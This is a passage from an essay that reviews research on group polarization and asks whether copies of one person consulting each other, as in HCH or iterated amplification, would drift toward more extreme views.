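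The theory does not always predict polarization, even for different people. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all know the same two arguments for closing the street, and each knows a different one against. Each starts at 2 to 1 in favour, but together they have two arguments for and three against, so the theory predicts that they will end up slightly opposed if they share everything. The direction of the shift depends on which side the unshared arguments favour. This is usually the side the group already leans to, but only because the members' leanings and their unshared arguments both come from the same pool of arguments, most of which favour that side.

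Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, explain why factual questions tend to have lopsided pools of arguments. Strong evidence for a claim is, by definition, much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, so people should find more strong evidence for a true claim than against it. The researchers simulated groups in a world with three possible pieces of evidence for a claim and three equally strong ones against. Agents started with some of the evidence and passed it to one another for 25 rounds. In most of the 800 runs, groups that leaned one way ended up leaning further that way. The shift was sharper in larger groups, where the evidence entered the discussion sooner.

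These agents weighed evidence correctly and had no wish to please anyone, so a group can become more extreme without making a mistake. Proietti's *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* reaches a similar result with a formal model of the theory, in which simple and rational updating can polarize a group. But the simulated agents started with different evidence, whereas the copies of Hugh all start with the evidence he happened to collect. More copies add no new evidence unless they do work that Hugh has not done.

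### Tests of the theory

To show that arguments cause the shift, researchers have to separate hearing an argument from learning where the speaker stands. In 1973, Burnstein and Vinokur did this by having group members argue either for a choice they had made or for one they had not. Members knew that the others might be doing either, so they could not tell what anyone else really thought. Opinions still shifted when members argued for their real choices.

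*Novel argumentation and attitude change* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978) reports two later studies that tested whether the arguments have to be new. The arguments came from people responding to choice dilemmas like Stoner's. Participants found arguments that were both valid and novel more persuasive than those that were only valid or only novel. Other participants then read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes moved in the direction of the novel arguments rather than the familiar ones. This result counts most against polarization among copies, because an argument that Hugh has already considered should have little effect on him when a copy repeats it. However, these participants read the arguments instead of discussing them, so the result doesn't show how much of the shift in a real discussion comes from novelty.

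The theory also predicts that if half the members of a group lean one way and half the other, the two halves will move towards each other, because each has arguments that the other has not heard. Social comparison predicted instead that they would move further apart. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved a long way towards each other. The groups also polarized in the usual way, but by much less. The depolarization was weaker on more popular topics, as the theory predicts, presumably because people had already heard most of the arguments on them.

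Burnstein and Vinokur concluded from their studies that arguments alone adequately explain polarization. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), they argued that comparison with others was neither necessary nor sufficient for it, a claim other psychologists disputed. Burnstein and Vinokur also speculated about how to extend their theory to "argument-poor settings", where people have few new reasons to exchange. Copies with perfect recall would be the extreme case of such a setting.

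In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) propose a different explanation, in which the more extreme members of a group form a majority more easily than the moderate ones, and the group's consensus then forms around them. They ran online discussions in which they varied the side of the issue, how much the members disagreed, and who could communicate with whom. The results fitted their models and challenged existing theories, so persuasive arguments may not fully explain the shift. This explanation also gives no reason to expect polarization among identical copies, since no copy would be more extreme than the others.

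*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used language models to test the theory that new arguments cause the shift. It gave agents in simulated discussion groups the rule "You find it easier to agree with an argument you have not heard before." The rule changed the shift by only 0.19 points, which did not establish an increase in polarization. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because telling agents to value new arguments doesn't give them any new arguments to exchange.

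### Do people average arguments or add them up?

In the example of the three neighbours, pooling arguments raises the share in favour from 67% to 86% and the balance (arguments for minus arguments against) from 1 to 5, so it hardly matters which measure people judge by. But the example is special, because the neighbours share their only argument against and none of their arguments for. If each neighbour instead knew a random sample of the pool, combining the samples would increase the expected balance but not the expected share, because each sample would have, on average, the same share in favour as the whole pool. So if people judge an issue by the share of arguments on each side, a lopsided pool is not enough to explain why groups polarize.

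Psychologists have directly tested whether people combine information by averaging it or adding it up. In a 1965 experiment, Norman Anderson asked participants how much they would like a person described by a few adjectives. Participants gave higher ratings after reading two very favourable adjectives than after reading two very favourable and two mildly favourable ones. The mildly favourable adjectives would have raised the rating if people added up the information, but they lowered it, as they would if people averaged it.

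However, Anderson's participants also gave higher ratings to a person with four very favourable adjectives than to one with two. Simple averaging can't explain this, since the average is the same. His solution was that people start with a neutral impression and average it in with everything else, so that more information gradually outweighs it. If each argument counts as +1 or −1, and the neutral starting point has weight $w_0$, the resulting view is

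$$\frac{\text{arguments for} - \text{arguments against}}{w_0 + \text{arguments for} + \text{arguments against}}.$$

If $w_0$ is zero, this is a simple average. If $w_0$ is very large, the number of arguments hardly affects the denominator, so the view rises almost in proportion to the balance, as it does with adding. With $w_0 = 1$, each neighbour moves from 0.25 to about 0.63 on a scale from −1 to +1.

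A perfectly rational person would sometimes add up the arguments. Suppose each argument is independent of the others and is twice as likely to turn up if its conclusion is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and hears two arguments for and one against should then put the odds at 2 to 1. With six for and one against, the odds should be 32 to 1, because each argument doubles or halves them, which is addition on a logarithmic scale. But the arguments about a high street are not independent, since quiet and clean air both follow from having fewer cars. Many are also about what people want. Adding them would therefore often exaggerate their force.

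Groups can also become more extreme when their members average arguments. Assaad and colleagues describe an earlier model by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache in which agents average the arguments they are considering, which are the ones they met most recently. Agents mostly talk to others like them, and these clusters become more extreme. Forgetting probably contributes, because once everyone in a cluster has stopped considering an argument against their view, nobody is left to bring it up. Hugh's copies would be less vulnerable if they can go back to their memories and find the argument again.

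### When copies do not remember everything

Copies of one person can surprise each other because each may recall different arguments from the same memory. Suppose Hugh knows six arguments for closing the high street and four against, but recalls only three at a time. If all ten are equally easy to recall, a copy retrieves on average 1.8 arguments for and 1.2 against, so the share in favour is 60% and the balance (arguments for minus arguments against) is +0.6. Suppose several copies each retrieve three arguments at random and send them to Hugh, who crosses out any repeats. With $n$ copies, the chance that at least one of them retrieves a given argument is $1 - 0.7^n$, so the expected balance is $2(1 - 0.7^n)$.

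| Copies who report | Different arguments, on average | Expected share in favour | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 60% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 60% | +1.3 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 60% | +1.9 |
| Enough to recall all ten | 10.0 | 60% | +2.0 |

Pooling causes no expected shift if Hugh's view follows the share of arguments in favour. If it follows the balance, his leaning more than triples, even though he had already learned everything the copies told him. Anderson's formula gives a result between the two: with $w_0 = 1$, one average sample produces a view of 0.15 and all ten arguments produce 0.18, an amplification factor of about 1.2. The result depends heavily on how people combine arguments, and Anderson's experiment suggests that adding, which gives the largest shift, is probably wrong.

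Individual copies can differ widely from the expected share. Half retrieve two arguments for and one against, and a sixth retrieve three for and none against. The remaining third retrieve more arguments against than for, so they would lean against the closure if they judged only by those arguments. If the copies then pooled all their arguments and averaged, they would all finish at 60%. The group's average would not move, but the typical copy would depolarize, ending up closer to neutral, because samples of three tend to be more lopsided than the full set of ten.

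For this to work, the copies must remember different things. Two identical copies who get the same question in the same circumstances will recall the same three arguments, unless chance affects what comes to mind. In HCH, most of the variety would have to come from the questions. The copy asked about the shops will think of deliveries and elderly customers, while the copy asked about the traffic will think of buses and diverted cars. Each could also work out a consequence that Hugh has never considered, which would be a new argument. The theory doesn't require these new arguments to favour the closure.

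Some evidence suggests that differences in memory can increase polarization. In *Juror Judgments and Discussion*, Kaplan and Miller (1976) played recordings of a trial to mock juries of six women. The facts made the defendant look guilty in one version and innocent in the other. Some juries heard the facts in the same order, while in others each juror heard them in a different order. Discussion made jurors surer of guilt in the first version and of innocence in the second, and both shifts were larger when the jurors had heard the facts in different orders. Kaplan and Miller suggest that jurors who have heard the same facts may remember different ones, and so still have something to tell each other. The experiment is small, but it is the closest match to copies of one person who forget different things, since the jurors had the same information and differed mainly in what came to mind.

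Random forgetting is also less misleading than the forgetting we should expect, because someone who leans towards a conclusion may find arguments for it easier to recall. Suppose each of the six arguments for closing the street is twice as likely to come to mind as each of the four against. If every copy sends Hugh the first argument that occurs to him, 12 in 16 messages, or 75%, will favour the closure. If Hugh counts every message, he will think the case is three to one in favour. If he counts each argument once, and enough copies reply to recall all ten, he will get back to six for and four against, or 60% in favour.

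Hugh would need many copies, because the arguments against are slow to appear. After ten replies, he can expect about 4.4 different arguments for and 1.9 against, which is still about 70% in favour. After fifty, he can expect 6.0 for and 3.8 against, or about 61% in favour. Consulting enough copies could therefore correct his one-sided memory, as long as he does not mistake repetition for new information. If he counts repeated arguments as new, more copies will not help, because the share of messages in favour will stay at about 75%.

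The copies might also send only their best arguments. Assaad and colleagues simulated 50 agents who passed on only the evidence that had done most to persuade them. Agents who shared evidence at random eventually reached the same view, but those who shared only their best evidence settled into different opinions, because some of the weaker evidence never reached everyone. Identical copies would tend to choose the same best argument, so Hugh might receive it from all of them and never hear the seven or eight lesser points that should have tempered his view. Asking each copy for a full list, including the arguments he finds weak, would be an easy way to avoid this.

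### Would Hugh be convinced by his own argument?

Persuasive-arguments theory assumes that people accept a good argument when they hear one, but it's not obvious that a person would accept his own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 Americans five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain it. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation supposedly from somebody else, and could change their own answer. On one problem, the researchers told each participant that he had first chosen an answer he hadn't, and presented his real answer and explanation as another person's.

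Just over half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Among those who had not, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they wrongly believed was theirs. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% of those who missed the switch did the same. The participants who were fooled also showed some judgment, rejecting 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones in the first experiment, and 69% and 43% in the second.

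The share of right answers among the fooled participants in the first experiment also rose, from 41% to 62%, but the experiment's design could explain most of the rise. When someone had answered wrongly, the researchers told him that he had chosen what was in fact the right answer. If everyone had ignored the arguments and kept the answer he thought was his, about 59% would have ended up right. There is stronger evidence that people judge arguments better when the arguments seem to come from others: the fooled participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. By contrast, when participants in the second experiment first wrote down reasons for their quick, intuitive answers, they abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates.

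People may also have rejected their own arguments because they prefer to keep what they think is their own answer. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the same trick with estimates of life expectancy in eight countries, but gave no arguments. They measured how much weight people gave to advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), with 0.5 meaning the same weight as their own estimate. When the advice really came from elsewhere, the average weight was between 0.16 and 0.23 in the four experiments. When it was secretly the participant's own earlier estimate, the weight was somewhat higher, at 0.22 to 0.39. This was still below 0.5, so people favoured a number they had not chosen over their own estimate, because they thought the first number was theirs.

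Unlike these participants, Hugh isn't deceived. He knows that the reply comes from a copy of himself, and the reasoning will probably sound familiar. In an earlier experiment that Trouche and colleagues describe, Nigel Harvey and Clare Harries separated these two cues by sometimes giving people their own forecasts as advice and sometimes mislabelling who had made a forecast. People gave advice less weight only when it came from someone else and was labelled as someone else's. A copy's advice would come from Hugh's own mind and carry his name, so he would probably trust it more than a stranger's. If Hugh is at +2 and a copy who has studied the shops reports +4, a weight of 0.2 would move Hugh to +2.4, and a weight of 0.5 would move him to +3.

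The label may matter less when the copy gives reasons as well as a verdict. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that respect for a speaker affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but doesn't affect how good they think it is if they try equally hard. They point out that a competent audience finds a mathematical proof just as convincing when a scoundrel presents it. They also report an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations.

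Whether people agree with an argument's conclusion probably matters more than who made it. The participants who rejected their own arguments believed they had given a different answer, so the arguments seemed to contradict them, but Hugh will usually agree with his copies. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who agreed with a conclusion were more likely to accept an argument for it and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Edwards and Smith (1996) explain this with a model in which people who read an argument automatically search their memories and find evidence against it if it conflicts with their beliefs. They don't find such evidence when the argument fits their beliefs, so they test it less strictly.

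*Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) also found, in an experiment on energy policy, that people strongly tended to find arguments more persuasive when they matched their current attitude. A model that included this bias fitted the participants' changes of attitude significantly better than one in which people treated all arguments alike. Copies could therefore polarize even if their discoveries were balanced. Suppose they send Hugh three new arguments for closing the high street and three equally good ones against. If he already favours the closure, and gives full weight to the arguments for it and half weight to those against, the new arguments add up to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in favour. The bias could be even stronger in practice, because the copies who chose which arguments to send would have judged them in the same way.

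## Does comparison with others cause the shift, and would it work among copies?

A copy could send Hugh a verdict without reasons, so that he learns only that another adviser favours closing the high street. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that his view will shift little, because he has heard no new arguments. Its main rival, social comparison theory, predicts that his view may shift anyway, because people want to compare well with others and he has just learned what another adviser thinks. If so, copies could polarize without new arguments, but only if they cared how they compared with each other and were surprised by what they learned.

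### Staying a step ahead

On many issues, people admire one direction more than the other. Management students may admire boldness, for example, and members of a feminist group may admire firm feminist views. Most people like to think they are at least as far in the admired direction as the average member of their group. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote that being virtuous means being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree" (quoted in Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995, *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*).

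Before a discussion, people tend to assume they already lean further than others in the direction they admire. In one of Myers's dilemmas, a writer of cheap westerns wonders whether to attempt a serious novel. A typical participant would advise her to try if the chance of success were at least 4 in 10, but guesses that most others would want 5 or 6 in 10. When the group compares answers, he finds that he is no bolder than anyone else, and he lowers his figure so that he will be.

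Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all favour closing the high street, each with a support rating of +2. Each thinks the other two are at +1 and likes to be one point ahead. When they find out that everyone is at +2, each moves to +3. The average rises by a point although nobody has heard an argument. If they had guessed correctly, learning the others' positions would not have moved them.

People's wrong guess about others is well documented. *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) cites more than a dozen studies in which people gave their own answer to a dilemma, estimated the average person's answer, and then named the answer they most admired. Their own answer usually fell between the other two. However, this pattern appears only when people give their own answer first, so the order of the questions may help create it.

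There is less evidence that misjudging the others drives the shift. If it did, people who misjudged the others most should move furthest, but Hale reports that correlational studies did not find this. Experiments that grouped people by the size of their misjudgment had mixed results. In one, groups shifted more when their members' own answers were further from the answers they admired. Perhaps people hold back from a position they admire because they think others would find it excessive, and move towards it once they see that others are less moderate than they thought.

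### Positions without arguments

The theory implies that people should shift after seeing other people's positions, even without discussion. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt tested this in 1967 and found a substantial shift towards risk. According to Sunstein, it was about half as large as the shift that discussion produced.

Several later experiments found no significant shift from mere exposure to others' answers, possibly because participants had already committed themselves to an answer and felt awkward about changing it without being given a reason. Myers and his colleagues therefore showed people an earlier group's answers before asking for their own. These people gave more extreme answers than the earlier group, and the difference was about as large as the usual effect of discussion. "About half" may therefore be too low, because people are reluctant to revise an answer they have already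 given.

In 1977 Myers added another step by showing a fresh group the answers of people who had already shifted in this way. The fresh group was more extreme than the original one, but no more extreme than the people whose answers it had seen. If people always wanted to be slightly ahead of the average they saw, the second round should have produced a second shift. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that comparison soon stops producing shifts, perhaps when people reach the position they admire.

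People also shift when nobody they know will see the result. Lee (2009), in *Does Optimal Distinctiveness Contribute to Group Polarization?*, describes a 1975 experiment by Blascovich, Ginsburg and Veach in which participants privately rated an issue from −7 to +7, saw the ratings of their fellow group members, and privately rated it again. The other members did not exist, and their invented ratings were all on the participant's side of the issue. Participants' second ratings were more extreme than their first. Lee asks why anyone would shift in private if the aim were to impress others. Social comparison theorists can answer that people also want to think well of themselves, but this makes the theory harder to test, because private and public shifts would then both support it.

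A simpler explanation is that people treat others' positions as information. If five sensible people would take the job with the uncertain company at lower odds than I would, they may know something I don't. Sunstein points out that mere-exposure experiments cannot rule this out. Robert Baron and Gard Roper came closer to ruling it out in 1976 with an experiment on the autokinetic effect, the illusion that a stationary point of light in a dark room is moving. Brauer and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that seeing other people's responses is enough to cause polarization. People have little to argue about in how far a light seems to move, so new arguments are an unlikely cause. But someone who is unsure what he saw still has good reason to treat other people's estimates as evidence.

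Learning other people's positions might also prompt people to think of reasons. In 1975 Burnstein and Vinokur showed participants other people's choices, then asked some to write down arguments about the same dilemma and gave the rest an unrelated task. Only those who wrote arguments shifted. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that comparison matters only because it prompts arguments. But the unrelated task could equally have stopped people from thinking about how they compared with the others, as Hale points out.

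### Arguments against comparison

For much of the 1970s, researchers tried to show that either comparison or argument alone could explain the shift. In one experiment, Burnstein, Vinokur and Yaacov Trope gave participants either five or twenty-five arguments, and the positions of either one or five other people. More arguments produced a larger shift, while more positions made no overall difference. But participants who saw five positions and few arguments did shift on some items, so comparison may have a detectable effect when there is little other information, as among copies.

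The same researchers also sorted the reasons people gave for their choices. Fewer than 10% were about the merits of boldness or caution, which people might be expected to mention if they wanted to be admirably bold or cautious. About 70% concerned the likely consequences of success or failure. The number of reasons about consequences correlated 0.63 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.16 for reasons about boldness and caution. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people who change their choices to keep up with their friends would write that down as their reason.

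In 1977 Glenn Sanders and Baron criticized Burnstein and Vinokur's 1973 experiment, which was meant to hide members' real opinions from each other. Only 14% of the members had no idea what the others thought, and 23% correctly guessed that everyone was defending their true position. When Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment, they found a shift on only one of five dilemmas. They thought that comparison motivated members to shift and that arguments made shifting easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that they found the critique unconvincing. The failed replication seems to me a more serious problem for them than the guesses, because a robust effect should have appeared on more than one dilemma.

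Vinokur and Burnstein ran a better test of the comparison explanation by putting three people from each side in one group. If members compare themselves mainly with those who share their values, each half should discover that its side is bolder than it had assumed, and the two halves should move apart. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, the students in the two halves moved closer to each other instead.

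The differences between topics also favour the explanation based on arguments. Sunstein reports that the halves converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on public questions such as capital punishment, where the arguments were already familiar. Matters of taste, such as whether basketball is better than football, fell in between. Still, the experiment counts against comparison only if members compared themselves mainly with their own half. Someone who compared himself with all five others would find an average near neutral and have no reason to move further from the opposing half.

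Daniel Isenberg pooled the published experiments in a 1986 meta-analysis. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. He concluded that the two usually operate together and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. The ranking is probably more reliable than the size of the gap, because hardly any of the experiments separated the two influences cleanly.

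Later researchers asked when each influence matters more. Martin Kaplan, who ran the mock-jury experiment on memory, concluded that arguments dominate on questions of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, while comparison has more influence on questions of value, such as how long the sentence should be. Hale proposed that comparison matters more when people find the task ambiguous, as some do with the choice dilemmas. In a 1976 study by Peter Reingen, 30% of participants could not correctly say whether accepting a 1 in 10 chance of success was riskier than insisting on 7 in 10. People confused by the scale may follow everyone else's answers.

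To test this, Hale showed students invented distributions of other people's choices, using either the usual scale or a clearer one. Other people's choices had more influence when the scale was ambiguous, and the content of the dilemma had more influence when the scale was clear. Some of the classic risky shift may therefore have come from people correcting a misreading. Copies would be little help in correcting one, since Hugh's advisers would tend to misread the question the same way he did.

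### When there is another side

Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, explains polarization mainly by group identity. People who think of themselves as members of a group form an image of its typical member and adjust their opinions to match. If that image is more extreme than the group's average, conforming to it makes the group more extreme. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) explain in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* that the image depends on which other groups the members compare themselves with. They predicted that a group would become more cautious when compared with a riskier group, take more risks when compared with a more cautious one, and not polarize when it fell between the two.

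In Turner's theory, the most typical position in a group is that of the member with the highest meta-contrast ratio. This ratio is a member's average distance from the other group divided by his average distance from the rest of his own group. The table shows how this works for four neighbours at +1, +2, +3 and +4, whose average is +2.5.

| Neighbour's position | Average distance from the other three | Ratio if the other group is at −1 | Ratio if the other group is at +5 |
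|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| +2 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| +3 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| +4 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

When the neighbours face opponents of the closure at −1, the most typical neighbour is at +3, so conformity raises the neighbours' average. When they instead face zealots at +5 who want to ban cars from the whole town, the most typical neighbour is at +2, so conformity lowers their average. The neighbours' own opinions and arguments are the same in both cases.

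The theory could also explain why opposed subgroups sometimes fail to converge. In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) found that drawing attention to the difference between two subgroups in the same discussion made them converge less. Vinokur and Burnstein's students may have converged so readily because nothing encouraged them to see themselves as two camps.

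An opposing group's role in ordinary polarization is more doubtful. Most classic experiments never mentioned one, so supporters of self-categorization theory have to assume that participants had one in mind. Krizan and Baron (2006) examined this assumption in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*. Their groups polarized as usual, but Lee notes that the participants did not report thinking about how other groups would answer or trying to differ from them. This finding makes self-categorization look like a special case rather than a general explanation, although people are not always aware of what influences them.

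The best-known evidence for the role of identity is a 1990 experiment by Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee. Participants used computers to discuss issues such as nuclear power and theatre subsidies. Some sat in separate rooms, and others sat at desks facing each other in one office. The researchers told some participants that their group consisted only of first-year psychology students and that the study would treat them as group members. They addressed the others as individuals. They also told everyone which view people like them tended to hold.

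Polarization was greatest among participants who could not see each other and whose group identity the researchers had emphasized. It was lowest among those who could not see each other and thought of themselves as individuals. Emphasizing the group made no significant difference among participants who sat face to face. Seeing the others presumably reminded people that they were a collection of individuals, whereas anonymity let them imagine the others as typical psychology students. Lea and Spears later reported that groups that conformed more had exchanged fewer messages and discussed the issues less, which is hard to explain if arguments caused the shift.

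Follow-up studies only partly agree. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) subtly prompted groups to value either efficiency or helpfulness, and anonymous groups followed the prompt in their work. But *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes* found no support for the theory's predictions about polarization when widely scattered computer users held discussions by e-mail for two weeks. *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* found that removing visual cues could increase polarization even when participants were identified. So the effect of not seeing one another may not depend only on a shared identity.

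### What one copy knows about another

Comparison should be weak among copies, because it depends on guessing wrongly where others stand, and Hugh is unlikely to guess wrongly about his copies. He is at +2, so he knows that a copy given the same question in the same circumstances will be at +2 as well. When the copy replies +2, he learns nothing about where he stands. He also can't hope to get ahead of his copies, since they would do whatever he did to get ahead.

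He also has no reputation to gain. Each copy answers one question for another copy and then takes no further part in the tree, so he never meets anyone who might think him timid. Hugh could still want to see himself as someone who supports bold plans, and a private wish like that seems to have been enough to cause the shift in the experiment with imaginary group members. But those participants believed they were comparing themselves with other people. Hugh would be comparing himself with his own copies, and it is hard to see how he could feel bolder or less bold than they are.

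There may be an exception if Hugh's first answer is more guarded than his real opinion. Suppose he privately favours the closure at +3 but says +2 because he expects most people to find +3 excessive. Alone with copies who share his opinion, he may say +3. The tree's answer would then be more extreme than his public one, although his private view would not have changed.

Being among copies of himself might instead make Hugh want to be different. According to optimal distinctiveness theory, people need both to belong and to stand out, so those who feel too similar to their group look for ways to differ from it. Lee tested whether this contributes to polarization by placing people in groups whose other members were all of their own sex or all of the opposite sex. The main analysis did not support the idea. Even if the idea is true of ordinary groups, identical copies who all tried to stand out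 in the same way would remain identical.

Much of this depends on Hugh knowing that his advisers are copies. If he thinks they are strangers, he may guess they are at +1, find they are at +2, and move to +3 to stay ahead. The amplification factor would then be 1.5, compared with 1 if he had known they were copies. He might also mistake their agreement for independent support, which is a separate error. In HCH as Christiano describes it, Hugh knows what the machine does. In iterated amplification, the human consults a trained system that only gradually comes to resemble him, and he could easily think of it as an outside expert.

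A copy who has studied the shops may still surprise Hugh by returning with a position of +4. But if Hugh then moves towards +4, he is learning from the copy's work, which would be sensible even if he didn't care how he compared with anyone.

Self-categorization is a more plausible route to polarization. Copies have more in common than any group of psychology students, and they exchange written messages without seeing each other, much like the participants who polarized most. But similarity alone does not give them an extreme position to conform to. If all the copies of Hugh are at +2, the average distance between them is zero, so the meta-contrast ratio is undefined, no copy is more typical than the rest, and the typical position is +2.

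The image could become more extreme if Hugh thinks of himself as part of a wider group. Suppose the question mentions that an angry shopkeepers' association is fighting the closure. Each copy may start to think of himself as one of the people who want fewer cars, a group that includes campaigners much more committed than he is. If he pictures its typical member at +4, he will feel some pull in that direction, and so will every other copy who reads the same words. No dissenter among them would remind the others that supporters of the closure vary.

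But this could also happen to Hugh if he read the same question alone, without any copies. Consulting them would add to the effect only if it made the two camps more prominent, for instance if the replies kept referring to "our side" and "the shopkeepers". Telling Hugh that his advisers are copies removes the surprise that comparison needs, but it may also encourage him to think of the tree as a team. That risk seems small when the question is how many customers arrive by car, and larger when it is how to answer the shopkeepers.

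## Can people become more extreme by repeating themselves?

Arguments and comparison make people more extreme only if others have something new to tell them, and a copy of Hugh usually has little to tell him. But people can also become more extreme on their own. Experiments since the 1970s have found that thinking about something for a minute or two, or stating an opinion of it several times, can push a person's opinion further in the direction it already leaned. A group whose members learned nothing from each other might still polarize because each member keeps repeating his own opinion.

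### Thinking it over

Thinking about someone or something can make a person's opinion of it more extreme. Psychologists call this the mere-thought effect, and Abraham Tesser did much of the early work on it. In 1973 he and a colleague, Sadler, gave participants a likeable or dislikeable partner, then let some of them think about the partner and distracted the rest. Those who thought about the partner ended up with more extreme opinions. They also listed more thoughts that fitted their opinion than the distracted participants did, and about the same number that did not fit.

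Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, tested whether thinking makes opinions more extreme by adding beliefs. They gave 64 students descriptions of imaginary people, each made up of four or eight adjectives, and selected ones the student moderately liked or disliked. The student reread a selected description, handed it back, and spent ninety seconds either thinking about the person or answering general knowledge questions. After thinking, 52% of opinions had become more extreme, compared with 39% after the distraction. The difference came from the four-adjective descriptions, since thinking had virtually no effect when there were eight adjectives.

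Their explanation is that a short description leaves more to fill in. Someone who reads that a person is warm and honest may decide that she is probably generous too, and each guess tends to match the first impression. The direct evidence for this is poor, because students in the two conditions listed similar thoughts. If the explanation is right, though, Hugh is more likely to become extreme about a subject he knows little about than about his own high street, where he has fewer gaps to fill.

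Thinking more about an opinion does not always make it more extreme. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) found that the effect reversed when people had too much time. These people struggled to come up with further thoughts and lost confidence in the ones they had. In 2013 Clarkson, Valente and colleagues found that people who were afraid of being wrong thought more about the evidence against their opinion, and some of them became more moderate. The kind of thinking may matter too. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) found slight polarization from mere thought but slight depolarization when people analysed their reasons. A copy of Hugh who works through a question for a day is presumably doing something closer to analysing his reasons.

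People may also talk themselves towards a view they would like to hold. *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which students read an interview with a politician and then learned whether she shared their politics. How much they wanted to like her predicted how their opinion of her later changed, although they had learned nothing more about her. So a person thinking alone need not drift in the direction of his first leaning. If Hugh thinks of himself as a friend of small shopkeepers, he might drift towards leaving the street open.

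### Saying it again

Early research found that people who had stated an opinion more often gave it faster, but their opinion was no more extreme. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suspected that the rating scales were hiding a change, because someone who had just circled 6 out of 9 would remember doing so and circle 6 again.

In one study, 150 students judged fifteen political issues, some more often than others. Half the students answered on a nine-point scale, while the other half only chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale. Students who had chosen between two words gave more extreme ratings to the issues they had judged more often. Repetition made no difference for students who had used the nine-point scale. This difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

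A forced choice might have made neutral people take sides, so in a second study 61 students said aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and could say that they had no strong feelings. Their ratings averaged 7.98 points from neutral, out of a possible 14, on issues they had not yet spoken about, and 9.08 on issues they had spoken about five times, which would be an amplification factor of about 1.14. The average was slightly lower after one statement, at 7.78, so the whole rise came later, most of it after the third. The spoken answers also tended to become shorter and more extreme with repetition, so that "I'm for it, as long as they protect the jobs" might become "I'm for it" by the fifth time.

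In a third study, students named the colours of Chinese characters printed in shades between red and blue. They later remembered the characters they had seen most often as closer to pure red or pure blue. There is little to argue about in a character's colour, so repetition can apparently exaggerate a judgment even without arguments.

But the students might only have been reporting their confidence. In *Real or Artifact?* Norris (2011) repeated the colour experiment, with some people answering on a numbered scale and others on a scale of actual shades. Repetition led to more extreme answers on the numbered scale but not on the shades. People who had named a colour many times were surer of it, and seem to have shown this by choosing a number nearer the end. Norris concluded that the effect comes partly from how people read scales and partly from a real change in judgment.

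Norris also describes a model by Judd and Brauer of how a real change could happen, using an imaginary person's opinion of a watch. He is fairly sure that the watch is cheap (+0.80) and trendy (+0.60), and suspects that its battery is poor (−0.30), so his first verdict is 1.10. The next time someone asks, he remembers that he liked the watch and counts this as another point in its favour, worth 0.16, for a total of 1.26. With more repetitions, he gives the favourable points more weight and forgets about the battery, until the total reaches 2.65. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that he adds the points together. If he averaged them instead, and counted his earlier verdict as a point equal to that average, remembering it would change nothing. His opinion would still become more extreme once he forgot about the battery.

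### Speaking and hearing in a group

In ordinary discussions, people both state their own opinions and hear other people's, so it is hard to tell which makes them more extreme. Brauer and colleagues separated the two by scheduling the conversation. They formed 35 groups of four students who leaned the same way on five national issues, such as publicly funded health care. The students also discussed a sixth issue on which they disagreed, because in pilot sessions people who agreed about everything tended not to take the exercise seriously.

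Each student had fifteen one-minute meetings with other members of the group. He spoke for thirty seconds about the issue named on a slip of paper while his partner kept quiet, and then they swapped roles. One student in each group gave his opinion on the first issue six times and heard about it twice. Another never spoke about it but heard about it three times. Across the timetable, how often students spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

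Afterwards, the students' views on the issues they had discussed were about a point further from neutral than their views on the other issues (5.81 against 4.84, out of a possible 14), after adjustment for their earlier views. Each statement a student made added 0.09 points. Each statement he heard added 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Each additional person he heard from added 0.21, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

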